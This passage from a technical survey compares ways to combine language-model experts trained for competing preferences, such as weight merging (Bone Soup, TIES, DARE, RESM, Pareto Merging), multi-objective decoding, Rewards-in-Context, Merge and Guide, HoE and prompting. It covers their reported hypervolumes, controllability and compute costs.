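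They choose β by training all the experts for a fifth of the usual steps at each of the values 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, then comparing the hypervolumes. For n objectives, these trials take as much training as 0.6n full runs, in addition to the n full runs that a rewarded soup also needs. Every run must also score its answers with all the reward models instead of one. Adding an objective later changes every column of B, so under this rule the developer has to retrain all the experts, while a rewarded soup needs only one new expert.

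### Bone Soup against rewarded soups

Xie and colleagues compared the two methods on six pairs of rewards, using T5-large for the three question-answering pairs and Llama-2 7B for the rest.

| Rewards | Hypervolume, rewarded soup | Hypervolume, Bone Soup | Controllability, rewarded soup | Controllability, Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Completeness, relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
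| Factuality, completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Helpfulness, humour | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two summary rewards | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Bone Soup had a larger hypervolume than the rewarded soup on all six pairs of rewards. With all three question-answering rewards at once, its front dominated even the one from weighted-reward training. It did worse than the rewarded soup on controllability for two reward pairs. For factuality and completeness, it put about four of the 55 pairs of settings in the wrong order, compared with one for the rewarded soup. On the summaries, both soups had a smaller hypervolume than Rewards-in-Context. GPT-4 preferred Bone Soup's answers to the rewarded soup's when it judged factuality and relevance, but no people judged the answers.

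The mixtures may not account for all of the improvement, because Xie and colleagues also enlarge the merged update by 10 to 50 percent, choosing the amount on validation data. This step improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness. They do not report enlarging the rewarded soups' updates in the same way, which would require no extra training.

Some of the gain also comes from steadier training. A single reward model sometimes gives bad signals, and other rewards can offset them. The expert trained mostly on factuality was more factual than the one trained on factuality alone, which had drifted from the reference model so quickly that it hit its KL limit and stopped training early. A developer with more stable single-reward runs might therefore see a smaller difference between the two methods.

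The exact proportions seem to matter less than the mixing. Xie and colleagues tried eight other matrices with uneven shares, and all ranked above the rewarded soup on every question-answering pair. One had an average rank of 4.00, almost as good as Bone Soup's 3.67. They used short trials to choose β, and selected 0.6 for all three pairs. After full training, 0.7 did better on one pair and 0.8 on another, but by 0.03 at most.

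### Trimming changes and electing a sign

A developer who already has single-reward experts can change the merging rule instead. The best-known alternative comes from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, and it has three steps:

1. Trim: in each expert's update, keep the largest changes (20 percent of them by default) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each parameter, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
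3. Merge: average only the changes that have this sign, ignoring zeros, and add the result to the starting model.

The table applies this to two parameters, assuming that trimming removes changes smaller than 0.01.

| Brevity expert | Completeness expert | Friendliness expert | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 0.040 | −0.030 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.040 |

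In the first row, only the brevity expert has made a substantial change. Plain averaging shrinks that change to a third of its size, while TIES keeps it at full size by leaving the other experts' small changes out of the average. Discarding small changes is probably harmless, since Yadav and colleagues found that models for eleven tasks performed about as well with only the largest fifth of their changes.

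In the second row, the brevity and completeness experts make opposing changes. TIES keeps the brevity expert's change in full and discards the completeness expert's. That makes sense if the conflict is an accident between two unrelated tasks. But with preferences, the conflict may be the trade-off the user wants to control, and a small net change may be the right compromise.

Sign election could also make a parameter jump when a user moves a preference slider slightly. Suppose a developer merges only the brevity and completeness experts from the second row, and multiplies each update by the user's coefficient before the election. With 44 percent on brevity, the weighted changes are 0.0176 and −0.0168, so the merged change is 0.0176. With 42 percent, they are 0.0168 and −0.0174, so the merged change is −0.0174. Under plain averaging, the merged change would only go from 0.0008 to −0.0006.

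TIES requires no training and can run without data, but its default settings do not always work well. On several language tasks with the T5-base model, TIES scored 69.7 percent with the default settings, while adding the updates with a common scaling factor scored 73.2 percent. Tuning the settings on validation data raised TIES to 73.9 percent.

### Dropping changes at random

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) introduced a simpler way to thin out updates, called DARE (drop and rescale). It sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, about nine changes in ten disappear and the rest become ten times as large. Developers then merge the thinned updates in the usual way or with TIES.

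DARE usually does little harm to a single model. Each output of a layer is a sum of many small contributions, and the enlarged changes make up, on average, for the missing ones. Yu and colleagues could remove 90 percent of the changes from fine-tuned models without much loss, and 99 percent from the largest models. Without rescaling, dropping just 30 or 40 percent made the models noticeably worse. DARE also requires the changes to be small. Those from ordinary fine-tuning usually stayed within 0.002, but further pre-training produced changes of around 0.03, and DARE then failed.

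Thinning makes experts less likely to change the same parameters. When two experts each keep a random tenth of their changes, only 10 percent of the changes one expert keeps fall on a parameter that the other also changes. With eight experts, 52 percent fall on a parameter that at least one other expert changes. This fits the finding in *EMR-Merging* (2024) that DARE generally fails when developers merge eight models, although it can reduce interference between two or three.

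DARE has a more basic limit when preferences conflict, because its rescaling keeps each layer's output the same on average. If the brevity and completeness updates cancel each other in a plain sum, they will also cancel on average after DARE. DARE can spread a conflict over different parameters, but it provides no way to determine which expert should prevail or to find a better compromise. It needs no data and very little compute, and it runs on an ordinary processor.

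### Weighting parameters by curvature

The quadratic theory suggests a more principled rule. Each parameter has its own ideal coefficient, which depends on how fast each reward falls when that parameter moves. Fisher merging, which Yadav and colleagues use as a baseline, approximates this. For each expert and each parameter, it measures how sensitive the log-probabilities of the expert's outputs are to the parameter, and averages the square of that sensitivity over some data. Call the result F. The merged value of parameter j, with preference weights added to the original rule, is

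θʲ = (μ₁F₁ʲθ₁ʲ + … + μₙFₙʲθₙʲ) / (μ₁F₁ʲ + … + μₙFₙʲ)

If F is the true curvature, this rule gives x and y the separate coefficients needed in the two-parameter example, so it reaches the best model exactly.

Real preference experts will probably benefit less. F measures how sensitive a model's probabilities are, not how sensitive its reward is. Experts that are close together have nearly the same F, so the rule does little more than set λ = μ. The quadratic theory is unreliable for experts that are far apart. Separate coefficients also cannot account for parameters that affect a reward jointly.

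Fisher merging requires a round of gradient computations on sample data for each expert, plus one stored number per parameter. Yadav and colleagues tested merging methods on T5-large models trained for different tasks rather than competing preferences. Plain averaging scored 59.6 percent, Fisher merging 64.6 and TIES 76.9, while separate models for each task scored 88.8.

### Selective rules on preference experts

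Yang and colleagues tested many of these rules, though not Fisher merging, on their experts for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table shows the average relative gain on the three objectives over the starting model, in percent.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 9.60 | −0.16 |
| TIES | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| DARE | 6.16 | 0.56 |
| DARE with TIES | 5.10 | 1.58 |
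| Breadcrumbs | 9.24 | −0.26 |
| TSVM | 13.00 | 2.45 |
| RESM | 14.97 | 3.36 |
| Best single model trained on mixed data | 10.16 | 1.53 |

TIES and DARE did worse than the rewarded soup on Llama and slightly better on Mistral. Breadcrumbs, which drops the largest changes as well as the smallest, came close to the soup on both. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rules of this kind show no stable pattern, and they find it hard to choose how many changes to drop.

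TSVM and RESM did best on both models. They treat each layer's update as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. TSVM uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix into simple pieces, ordered by size. It keeps the largest pieces, adjusts them so that those from different experts are at right angles, and adds them up. RESM is Yang and colleagues' own refinement. In each layer, it gives more weight to experts with more unusually large changes, and it chooses how many pieces to keep based on how many of the layer's parameters barely changed. Either adjustment alone raised the Llama gain from 13.0 percent to less than 14 percent. Both methods require computing the decompositions, but no training or extra data.

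On Llama, most of RESM's lead over the soup comes from OR-Bench, the test of needless refusals, where RESM scored 69.3 and the soup 50.1. The soup did slightly better on average across the helpfulness tests and on the safety test SALAD-Bench. On Mistral, RESM beat the soup on helpfulness, honesty, safety and needless refusals, but every merging rule in the study left the model less honest than it started. A merging rule can reduce accidental damage between experts, but it can't add honesty that the experts collectively lack.

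All these experiments produced one balanced model from each set of experts. None varied the preference weights to test whether the merged model's behavior changed to match, so they provide no evidence that TIES, DARE or RESM would work for a user who sets those weights with a slider.

### Learning the merge for each set of weights

The rules so far use fixed formulas. Another approach is to train a small number of merging coefficients while the experts stay frozen. *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (Jeong, Lee and Yoon, 2026) does this for LoRA adapters. An adapter of rank 16 is a sum of 16 rank-one matrices, and the paper's method, TARA, learns a separate coefficient for each one. The "preference" in the title is a set of weights over tasks, such as recognising traffic signs or house numbers, and does not describe what kind of answer a person likes.

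Some of the findings are still relevant to preference experts. When Jeong and colleagues changed the weights, the most important directions in the adapters changed substantially, so coefficients tuned for one user may work badly for another. They also merged six LLaMA-3 8B adapters for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the full updates kept an average of 74.6 percent of the separate models' accuracy, compared with 71.9 percent for combining the adapters' A and B factors separately (the shortcut that adds stray cross terms) and 80.3 percent for TARA.

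TARA takes up to 500 training steps on small batches of unlabelled data. It rewards the merged model for making confident predictions, which tend to be correct for a classifier. But confidence doesn't show whether an answer fits a user's preferences, because a model can be very confident in a long-winded or rude answer. A developer would have to score generated text with reward models instead, which is much slower. Each new set of weights also requires another round of training.

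### Pareto Merging

Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, avoid this repetition by learning a whole family of merged models in one run. The model for a user with weights μ is

θ(μ) = θ* + μ₁M₁ + … + μₙMₙ

Here θ* is an ordinary merge that all users share. Each M is a small low-rank correction for one objective, and the corrections share most of their parameters. At each training step, the method draws a random μ, builds the model for that μ and adjusts the corrections to improve it. Chen and Kwok score each model with a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scalarization, so the family can include compromises on parts of the front that curve inwards. After training, the developer can delete the experts and build a new user's model with only a weighted sum.

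Pareto Merging was tested on image classifiers. With two experts, the finished family of models had 114.0 million parameters, against 226.7 million for a rewarded soup, which has to keep both experts. Training took 0.28 hours on one graphics processor. With eight experts, AdaMerging, an existing method that learns separate coefficients for each layer, reached an average accuracy of 80.1 percent. Pareto Merging raised this to 84.9 percent with equal weights, and to 85.5 percent when the user gave half the weight to the task being measured. The separate experts averaged 90.5 percent.

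Both methods in that comparison train on the unlabelled test images. Without any data, Pareto Merging can only optimize for keeping the model's parameters close to those of the experts. In that setting, it improved the equal-weight result only from 69.1 to 69.2 percent, though users with a priority still gained about two points.

The family also fits users with extreme preferences less well. With all the weight on classifying satellite scenes, the two-expert version scored 94.8 percent. A rewarded soup with the same weighting is the scene expert alone, and the model tuned separately for that task scored 96.1 percent.

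Chen and Kwok leave language models to future work. Saving storage would be a weaker reason to use their method there, since preference experts are often small LoRA adapters already. Training would also be harder. If reward models had to score generated answers for randomly drawn weights, the merge would become a reinforcement learning run over all users at once. Prompted-MORL already does much the same, and merging was meant to avoid such a run.

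### Pruning and a learned map in RecSoup

*RecSoup* (Jia, Xie and Zhang, 2026) applies merging to recommender systems. The experts are trained for two conflicting goals, accuracy (ranking the item a user will choose next near the top) and diversity. Xie and Zhang also worked on Bone Soup.

RecSoup first prunes each update. It scores every change by its share of the update's squared length and its overlap with the other experts' changes to the same parameter. It keeps the highest-scoring changes until they account for 90 to 95 percent of the squared length, which usually leaves 40 to 70 percent of the changes. The overlap ignores signs. Jia and colleagues reason that accuracy and diversity often pull an important parameter in opposite directions, so opposite signs are no reason to delete either change. When signs conflict, TIES keeps the changes with one sign and discards the others.

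A single linear layer then converts μ into λ. It resembles Bone Soup's formula λ = B⁻¹μ, except that Jia and colleagues learn the layer's parameters from a sample of the training data. They train the layer once for all users and keep the experts frozen.

RecSoup had a larger hypervolume than a rewarded soup in all nine combinations of three recommendation models and three datasets, by between 0.6 and 29 percent. Its controllability was higher in three cases, lower in three and equal in three. The learned map improved hypervolume more consistently than the pruning did. Replacing the map with λ = μ reduced the hypervolume every time, while skipping the pruning did no harm in one case and improved the result in another. With the same merging coefficients, RecSoup's pruning beat TIES's by 2 to 5 percent on a film-ratings dataset.

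These recommenders are tiny compared with language models, and they lack the long shared pre-training that keeps preference experts close together. Jia and colleagues found that updates for accuracy and diversity shared no dominant direction, and they argue that plain averaging therefore suits recommenders poorly. Language-model experts may have less need for pruning. The learned map seems more likely to transfer, since a poor choice of λ also loses much of the attainable reward in language models. But a recommender's training loss shows directly how to adjust λ, whereas adjusting it for a reward on generated text requires sampling many answers or searching.

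### One balanced model or one per user

According to *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), developers used merging in building Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. Both companies published fixed weights, so in these cases merging helped produce one model for everyone rather than adapt a model to individual users.

Making one balanced model is easier because the developer needs only one good mixture and can discard the bad ones. Xie and colleagues add that most merging research combines different tasks, which interfere only mildly, while preferences such as relevance and completeness often conflict directly. For example, a complete answer is likely to include something irrelevant.

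Merging for each user requires that every available mixture work and that changing a weight shift the model's behavior in the intended direction. With three objectives and weights set in steps of 0.1, a developer who wants to check every mixture for safety also has to test 66 models instead of one.

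## Methods that combine preferences without averaging weights

A merged model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, but some other methods run several models for every word of an answer. Others train a single model that takes the user's preferences as input. The simplest method puts the preferences in the prompt of an existing model. Several of these methods have scored higher than plain merging in published tests, but most need more compute to run, are harder to extend, or follow the user's weights less reliably.

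### Adding up the experts' predictions

Multi-objective decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the experts separate. To choose the next token, it runs every expert on the prompt and the text so far. It then multiplies each expert's log-probability for a candidate token s by the user's weight, adds up the results, and picks the token with the highest total:

μ₁ log π₁(s) + … + μₙ log πₙ(s)

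This approximates the normalised product, the best compromise under a KL penalty, one token at a time.

Suppose an answer about tides begins "Tides come from the", and any of three words could come next. The table gives each expert's probability for each word, then the totals for three users, with the weight on brevity listed first.

| Next word | Brevity expert | Completeness expert | μ = (0.8, 0.2) | μ = (0.5, 0.5) | μ = (0.2, 0.8) |
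|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 60% | 10% | −0.87 | −1.41 | −1.94 |
| gravitational | 38% | 40% | −0.96 | −0.94 | −0.93 |
| combined | 2% | 50% | −3.27 | −2.30 | −1.34 |

The first total is 0.8 × ln 0.60 + 0.2 × ln 0.10 = −0.87. The user who mostly wants brevity gets "Moon", and the other two get "gravitational". The completeness expert's most probable word, "combined", is chosen only if completeness has a weight above 93 percent, because the brevity expert gives it such a low probability. Both experts then process the lengthened text, and the calculation is repeated for the next word.

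The experts need to share a tokenizer, so that their candidate tokens match, but they can differ in size and architecture. In the mixture of coding, safety and general models described earlier, the coding model had seven billion parameters and the other two had 13 billion. The three models can't be averaged because their matrices have different shapes. Compared with the coding model alone, the best mixture raised a maths score from 33 to 44 and almost eliminated toxic output. However, one of the larger models scored 49.5 in maths by itself.

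### Decoding against merging

Decoding's 12.8 percent lead over merging, for equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, came with less helpful answers.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Merging | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Shi and colleagues compared decoding with merging on ten weightings that included all three objectives. Decoding scored higher on seven. Merging scored higher on the other three, which all gave helpfulness at least 40 percent of the weight. For a user who put 80 percent of the weight on helpfulness, merging scored 1.27 and decoding 1.19.

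Decoding did worse than weighted-reward training on harmlessness and humour. In a separate test on preferences for better and safer answers, it also did slightly worse than MODPO, a form of DPO that trains a new model for each set of weights.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained three Mistral-7B experts with DPO, for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and combined them equally. The merged model scored 41.9 on verbosity, while every expert scored at least 44.4, so linear mode connectivity did not hold here. Averaged over five qualities, decoding scored 59.5, the best single expert 59.0 and merging 57.8. Decoding also beat merging when they trained the experts with three other penalties, but it scored below the best expert with two of them.

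Every expert has to run for each token during decoding. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* that decoding with three experts took about 3.1 times as long as with a single model. If the experts are adapters on one base model, they need little extra memory, but each still has to process the text separately. Using more processors can shorten the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

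Combining predictions during decoding makes it easier to serve many users at once. The method applies a user's preference weights only when it adds up the predictions, so requests with different preference weights can share a batch, unlike requests to merged models whose adapters have been folded into the model.

### Writing the target scores in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context, the method of Yang and colleagues, fine-tunes only one language model. The developer scores existing answers with every reward model, adds the scores to the prompts, and fine-tunes the model to produce each answer from its prompt. For example, the prompt for a two-sentence answer about tides might include a 9 for brevity and a 1 for completeness. After training, the developer adds to each prompt the scores that the user's answer should have.

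The developer still has to turn preference weights into target scores. Setting every target to the maximum could call for an answer unlike any in the training data, and the model might respond unpredictably. Yang and colleagues base their conversion rule on the exact solution of a simplified optimisation problem. They report that the method uses about 10 percent of the GPU hours needed for weighted-reward training, because it replaces reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

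Its results vary greatly between tasks. In Xie and colleagues' tests, its hypervolume on summaries was twice that of a rewarded soup, but on helpfulness and harmlessness it was 0.45 against the soup's 1.06, and on helpfulness and humour 0.66 against 1.12. They suggest that the difference arises because the method uses supervised training, while the soup's experts are trained by reinforcement learning.

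Even on summaries, Rewards-in-Context followed small changes in the weights less reliably than the soup did, though larger changes can still have a strong effect. A slider based on this method would therefore have a wide range but uneven steps. In a test with five objectives, Li and colleagues raised the weights on complexity and verbosity from 0.2 to 0.33 each. The verbosity score of Rewards-in-Context rose from 43.8 to 49.9, but its correctness score fell from 70.7 to 62.4. The merged model's scores changed less, with verbosity rising from 41.9 to 44.3 and correctness falling from 68.0 to 67.5.

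### Making the weights depend on the preference

Other methods feed the preference into the model's parameters instead of its prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that conditional language policy, which Wang, Kidambi and colleagues presented in 2024, feeds the reward weights into the attention layers. Panacea, also from 2024, puts them into the singular values of a low-rank adapter, which determine how strongly each of the adapter's components acts.

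A developer can train one model for all users by making its parameters depend on preference weights. Each training step draws random weights, sets the parameters to match, and scores the model's answers by combining the rewards with those same weights. Pareto Merging learns its family of models in a similar way, but starts from expert models that are already trained.

The earlier two-parameter example shows how much this joint training can help. Its separate experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and a rewarded soup gives every user a model on the straight line between them. If we keep a straight line but choose its ends to minimize the average loss when every weighting is equally common, the ends move to (1, 0.27) and (3, −1.18). The table shows how much weighted reward each family of models loses compared with the best possible model for each user.

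| Weight on the second reward | Separate experts, λ = μ | Jointly chosen ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Average over all weights | 0.51 | 0.05 |

Joint training reduces the average loss by about 90 percent, and the resulting models take no more compute to run than before. Users who care about only one reward do worse, because neither endpoint is still the best model for its own reward. A more flexible dependence on μ could avoid this by following the curve of best models.

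The disadvantage is that all the parameters depend on one another, so a developer who adds an objective normally has to repeat the joint training. Researchers are still developing single-model methods, such as *One Model for All* (2026) and *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026).

### Merging first and guiding afterwards

*Merge and Guide*, which Xie and colleagues published in October 2025, combines merging with control over each token. It first merges a model for the user with Bone Soup, whose experts train on mixed rewards. Value models, which estimate from an unfinished answer how well the finished one will score, then adjust its word choices. At each step, the method picks the token s with the highest value of

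π(s) · exp(γV(s))

Here π(s) is the merged model's probability for the token, V(s) is the value model's score, and γ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the merged model gives "gravitational" 50 percent and "Moon" 40 percent, and the value scores are 0.2 and 0.6. With γ = 1, the results are 0.61 and 0.73, so the method writes "Moon".

The value scores can come from an explicit or an implicit value model. An explicit value model is trained to predict the final reward, which takes about 22 GPU hours per objective, and it scores every token in the vocabulary in one pass. An implicit value model uses the log-ratio between an expert's probability for a token and the reference model's. This needs no further training because the experts already exist, but both the expert and the reference model have to run for each generated token.

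Xie and colleagues also merge the value models, so the number of guides does not grow with the number of objectives. Each token then needs two model passes with explicit guidance and three with implicit guidance, instead of n + 1 and 2n + 1 for n objectives. Merging the explicit guides reduced the hypervolume by 1.9 percent for helpfulness and harmlessness, and by 7.9 percent for helpfulness and humour. The merged guides were at least as controllable as the separate ones in every test.

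Each cell below gives the hypervolume and then the controllability score. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Two summary rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 6.05, 1.00 | 8.54, 1.00 | 2.05, 0.91 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 6.22, 1.00 | 8.22, 1.00 | 2.02, 0.98 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.99, 0.69 | 3.52, 0.75 | 2.65, 0.84 |
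| Weighted-reward training | 5.84, 0.93 | 8.39, 1.00 | 2.03, 0.93 |
| Bone Soup | 6.87, 0.96 | 9.46, 0.98 | 2.56, 0.96 |
| Merge and Guide, explicit | 7.04, 1.00 | 10.09, 0.96 | 2.50, 0.98 |
| Merge and Guide, implicit | 7.17, 1.00 | 9.65, 0.96 | 2.72, 0.98 |

Most of the gain over rewarded soups comes from the first stage. Guidance with merged value models adds between 2 and 7 percent to Bone Soup's hypervolume in five of the six cases, but the explicit version lowers it on summaries. Guidance alone is not enough. When Xie and colleagues guided a single fixed model, its results stayed within a narrow region whatever the value of γ. Guidance can do little if the model gives every suitable word a low probability.

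The weighted-reward row probably understates that method's performance. Its controllability of 0.93 equals 14 correct pairs out of 15, the number of pairs six models form, which suggests the team trained only six models for this method and compared them with eleven settings of the others. Small differences in controllability are also unreliable. The same team measured 0.84 for a rewarded soup on helpfulness and harmlessness in its *Bone Soups* paper, but 1.00 here.

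A wider search over possible continuations raised the hypervolume on summaries by a further 9.6 percent, but nearly doubled the running time and slightly reduced controllability.

### Routing between experts in HoE

HoE, the hierarchical mixture of experts that Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, stays closer to merging. It keeps several low-rank adapters beside the base model and adds up their outputs in each layer:

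output = Wx + w₁B₁A₁x + … + wₖBₖAₖx

If the numbers w were fixed, this would be exactly a merged model. In HoE, small router layers calculate them from the layer's input x, so the mixture can change from one token to the next. In the answer to a test question about what to say to a friend who wears heavy makeup, the helpfulness adapter had the most influence on the opening words, and the harmlessness and humour adapters had more influence later.

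Li and colleagues build the system in three steps:

1. They compress the update of each finished expert into an adapter, and merge the experts at chosen weights to make further adapters for mixed preferences.

2. They train routers for particular sets of preference weights with PPO and leave the adapters unchanged. The training uses Tchebycheff scalarization, so it concentrates on the objective that falls furthest behind.

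3. For each user, they find the adapters and routers with the nearest preference weights and combine those.

For example, a user might have weights of 5/9 on helpfulness, 3/9 on harmlessness and 1/9 on humour. HoE can represent these preferences as 2/9 of an expert for helpfulness alone, 4/9 of one that weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally, and 3/9 of one that weights all three equally.

In the five-objective test with equal weights, HoE averaged 62.1, ahead of Rewards-in-Context at 61.1, multi-objective decoding at 60.0 and merging at 58.2. The next table shows scores for a Llama-3.1 model with eight billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a dataset that none of the methods used for training.

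| Preferences combined | Rewarded soup | Multi-objective decoding | Rewards-in-Context | HoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Harmless, humorous | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.58 |
| Humorous, helpful | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| All three | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

HoE did far better than merging on the combinations with humour but worse on helpfulness and harmlessness. PAD, the guided-decoding method of Chen and colleagues, reached 0.95 on that pair. Li and colleagues describe PAD's lead over HoE as slight.

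Routing does not seem to explain most of HoE's advantage. Li and colleagues also tested a version without routers, which, by the paper's formulas, combines harmlessness and humour by adding half of each adapter, as a merge would. It scored 1.48 on that pair, compared with 0.47 for the rewarded soup, and adding three routers raised the score only to 1.64. Most of the difference must come from the adapters, perhaps from the way Li and colleagues extract and rescale them. A rewarded soup built from the same adapters might come much closer to HoE's score.

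### Training time and running time

Li and colleagues also compared training and running times with three objectives on Llama-2 7B. Training times are in hours on four A100 graphics processors and include training the experts from scratch. Running times are multiples of a single model's running time.

| Method | Training runs | Training time | Parameters stored | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
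| Rewarded soup | 3 × 42 hours | 126 hours | 7.48 billion | 1.0 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 3 × 42 hours | 126 hours | 7.48 billion | 3.1 |
| Weighted-reward training, five weightings | 5 × 42 hours | 210 hours | 7.8 billion | 1.0 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 7 × 13 hours | 91 hours | 7.64 billion | 1.0 |
| HoE | 3 × 42 and 2 × 3.2 hours | 132 hours | 7.64 billion | 1.2 |

Li and colleagues call HoE mostly training-free because developers can often download trained experts, but this applies equally to merging and decoding. They give the size of HoE's routers as 8 million parameters in one place and about 80 million in another, though either figure is tiny compared with the base model.

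The time Rewards-in-Context saves depends on how many runs it needs. With the seven runs in the table, it takes 43 percent as much time as weighted-reward training. If one run were enough, it would take 6 percent, which is closer to Yang and colleagues' estimate.

At 42 hours per run, training three experts takes as long as training three separate compromise models, so merging saves training time only when users need four or more compromises. The saving is smaller when each run is short. Shi and colleagues needed 54 GPU hours for each PPO run but only 6 for each DPO run, including runs on weighted preferences. A developer who uses DPO and offers only a few presets could train a model for each one.

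Running costs matter more as use grows, because the developer pays for training once but pays for computation with every answer. In a busy service, tripling the running cost can soon cost more than a better training method would. The extra cost may be acceptable for a small group of users or for testing which mixtures work.

### Asking for the preference in words

A user can also state preferences in the prompt, such as "answer in two sentences, in a friendly tone". This requires no training, reward models or access to the model's weights, so it works even on a closed commercial model. An instruction can express preferences that a fixed set of weights cannot, such as wanting two sentences about the tides but two pages about a diagnosis.

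The main objection to prompts is that they give only rough control. Xie and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 on language models' trouble with small numerical differences, and see the same weakness in the low controllability of Rewards-in-Context. This is a fair criticism of a prompt that contains "humour 0.6", but it matters less for ordinary requests, since few people would notice the difference between 0.5 and 0.6. Existing products often offer coarse settings anyway. Xie and colleagues mention Bing's choice of more accurate, more balanced or more creative answers.

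Li and colleagues included prompting in their 2026 tests with Llama-3.1-8B, but it never came first. Across 14 combinations of dataset and preferences, HoE came first in 11 and PAD in the other three. Reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour scored the outputs, which favours methods that train on such rewards, although GPT-4's judgements broadly agreed with these scores.

This is limited evidence about current models. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and a frontier model of late 2026 presumably follows style requests much more closely. Neither Li and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues compare their methods with prompting such a model. Shen and colleagues tested written rules against tuned merging coefficients, and their results suggest that words can convey a good deal.

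Li and colleagues argue that trained methods can also handle objectives that are hard to put into words, such as the raw scores of particular reward models. Few users want a high reward model score for its own sake, but some real preferences may be just as hard to describe. For traits that people can name, prompting a strong model is the obvious first step. Training expert models makes more sense if prompting doesn't give enough control, or if the developer must use a small model that follows instructions poorly.

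### The methods side by side

In this table, n is the number of objectives. New weights are a different balance of the same objectives, while a new objective is a trait the developer has not trained for.

| Method | Models to train | Models run for each token | Access to weights | New weights | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-reward training | one per set of weights | 1 | needed for training | new run | new runs for users who want it |
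| Rewarded soup | n | 1 | needed, with a shared start | no training | one new expert |
| Bone Soup | n | 1 | needed, with a shared start | no training | retrain all experts |
| Multi-objective decoding | n | n | not needed once experts exist, only their token probabilities | no training | one new expert |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1, possibly over several runs | 1 | needed for training | no training | retrain |
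| Conditional language policy | 1 | 1 | needed | no training | retrain |
| Merge and Guide | n, plus n explicit value models if used | 2 or 3 | needed | no training | retrain all experts, and add a value model if explicit |
| HoE | n, plus small routers | 1, with several adapters | needed | no training | one new expert, and optionally new routers |
| Prompting | none | 1 | not needed | change the instruction | change the instruction |
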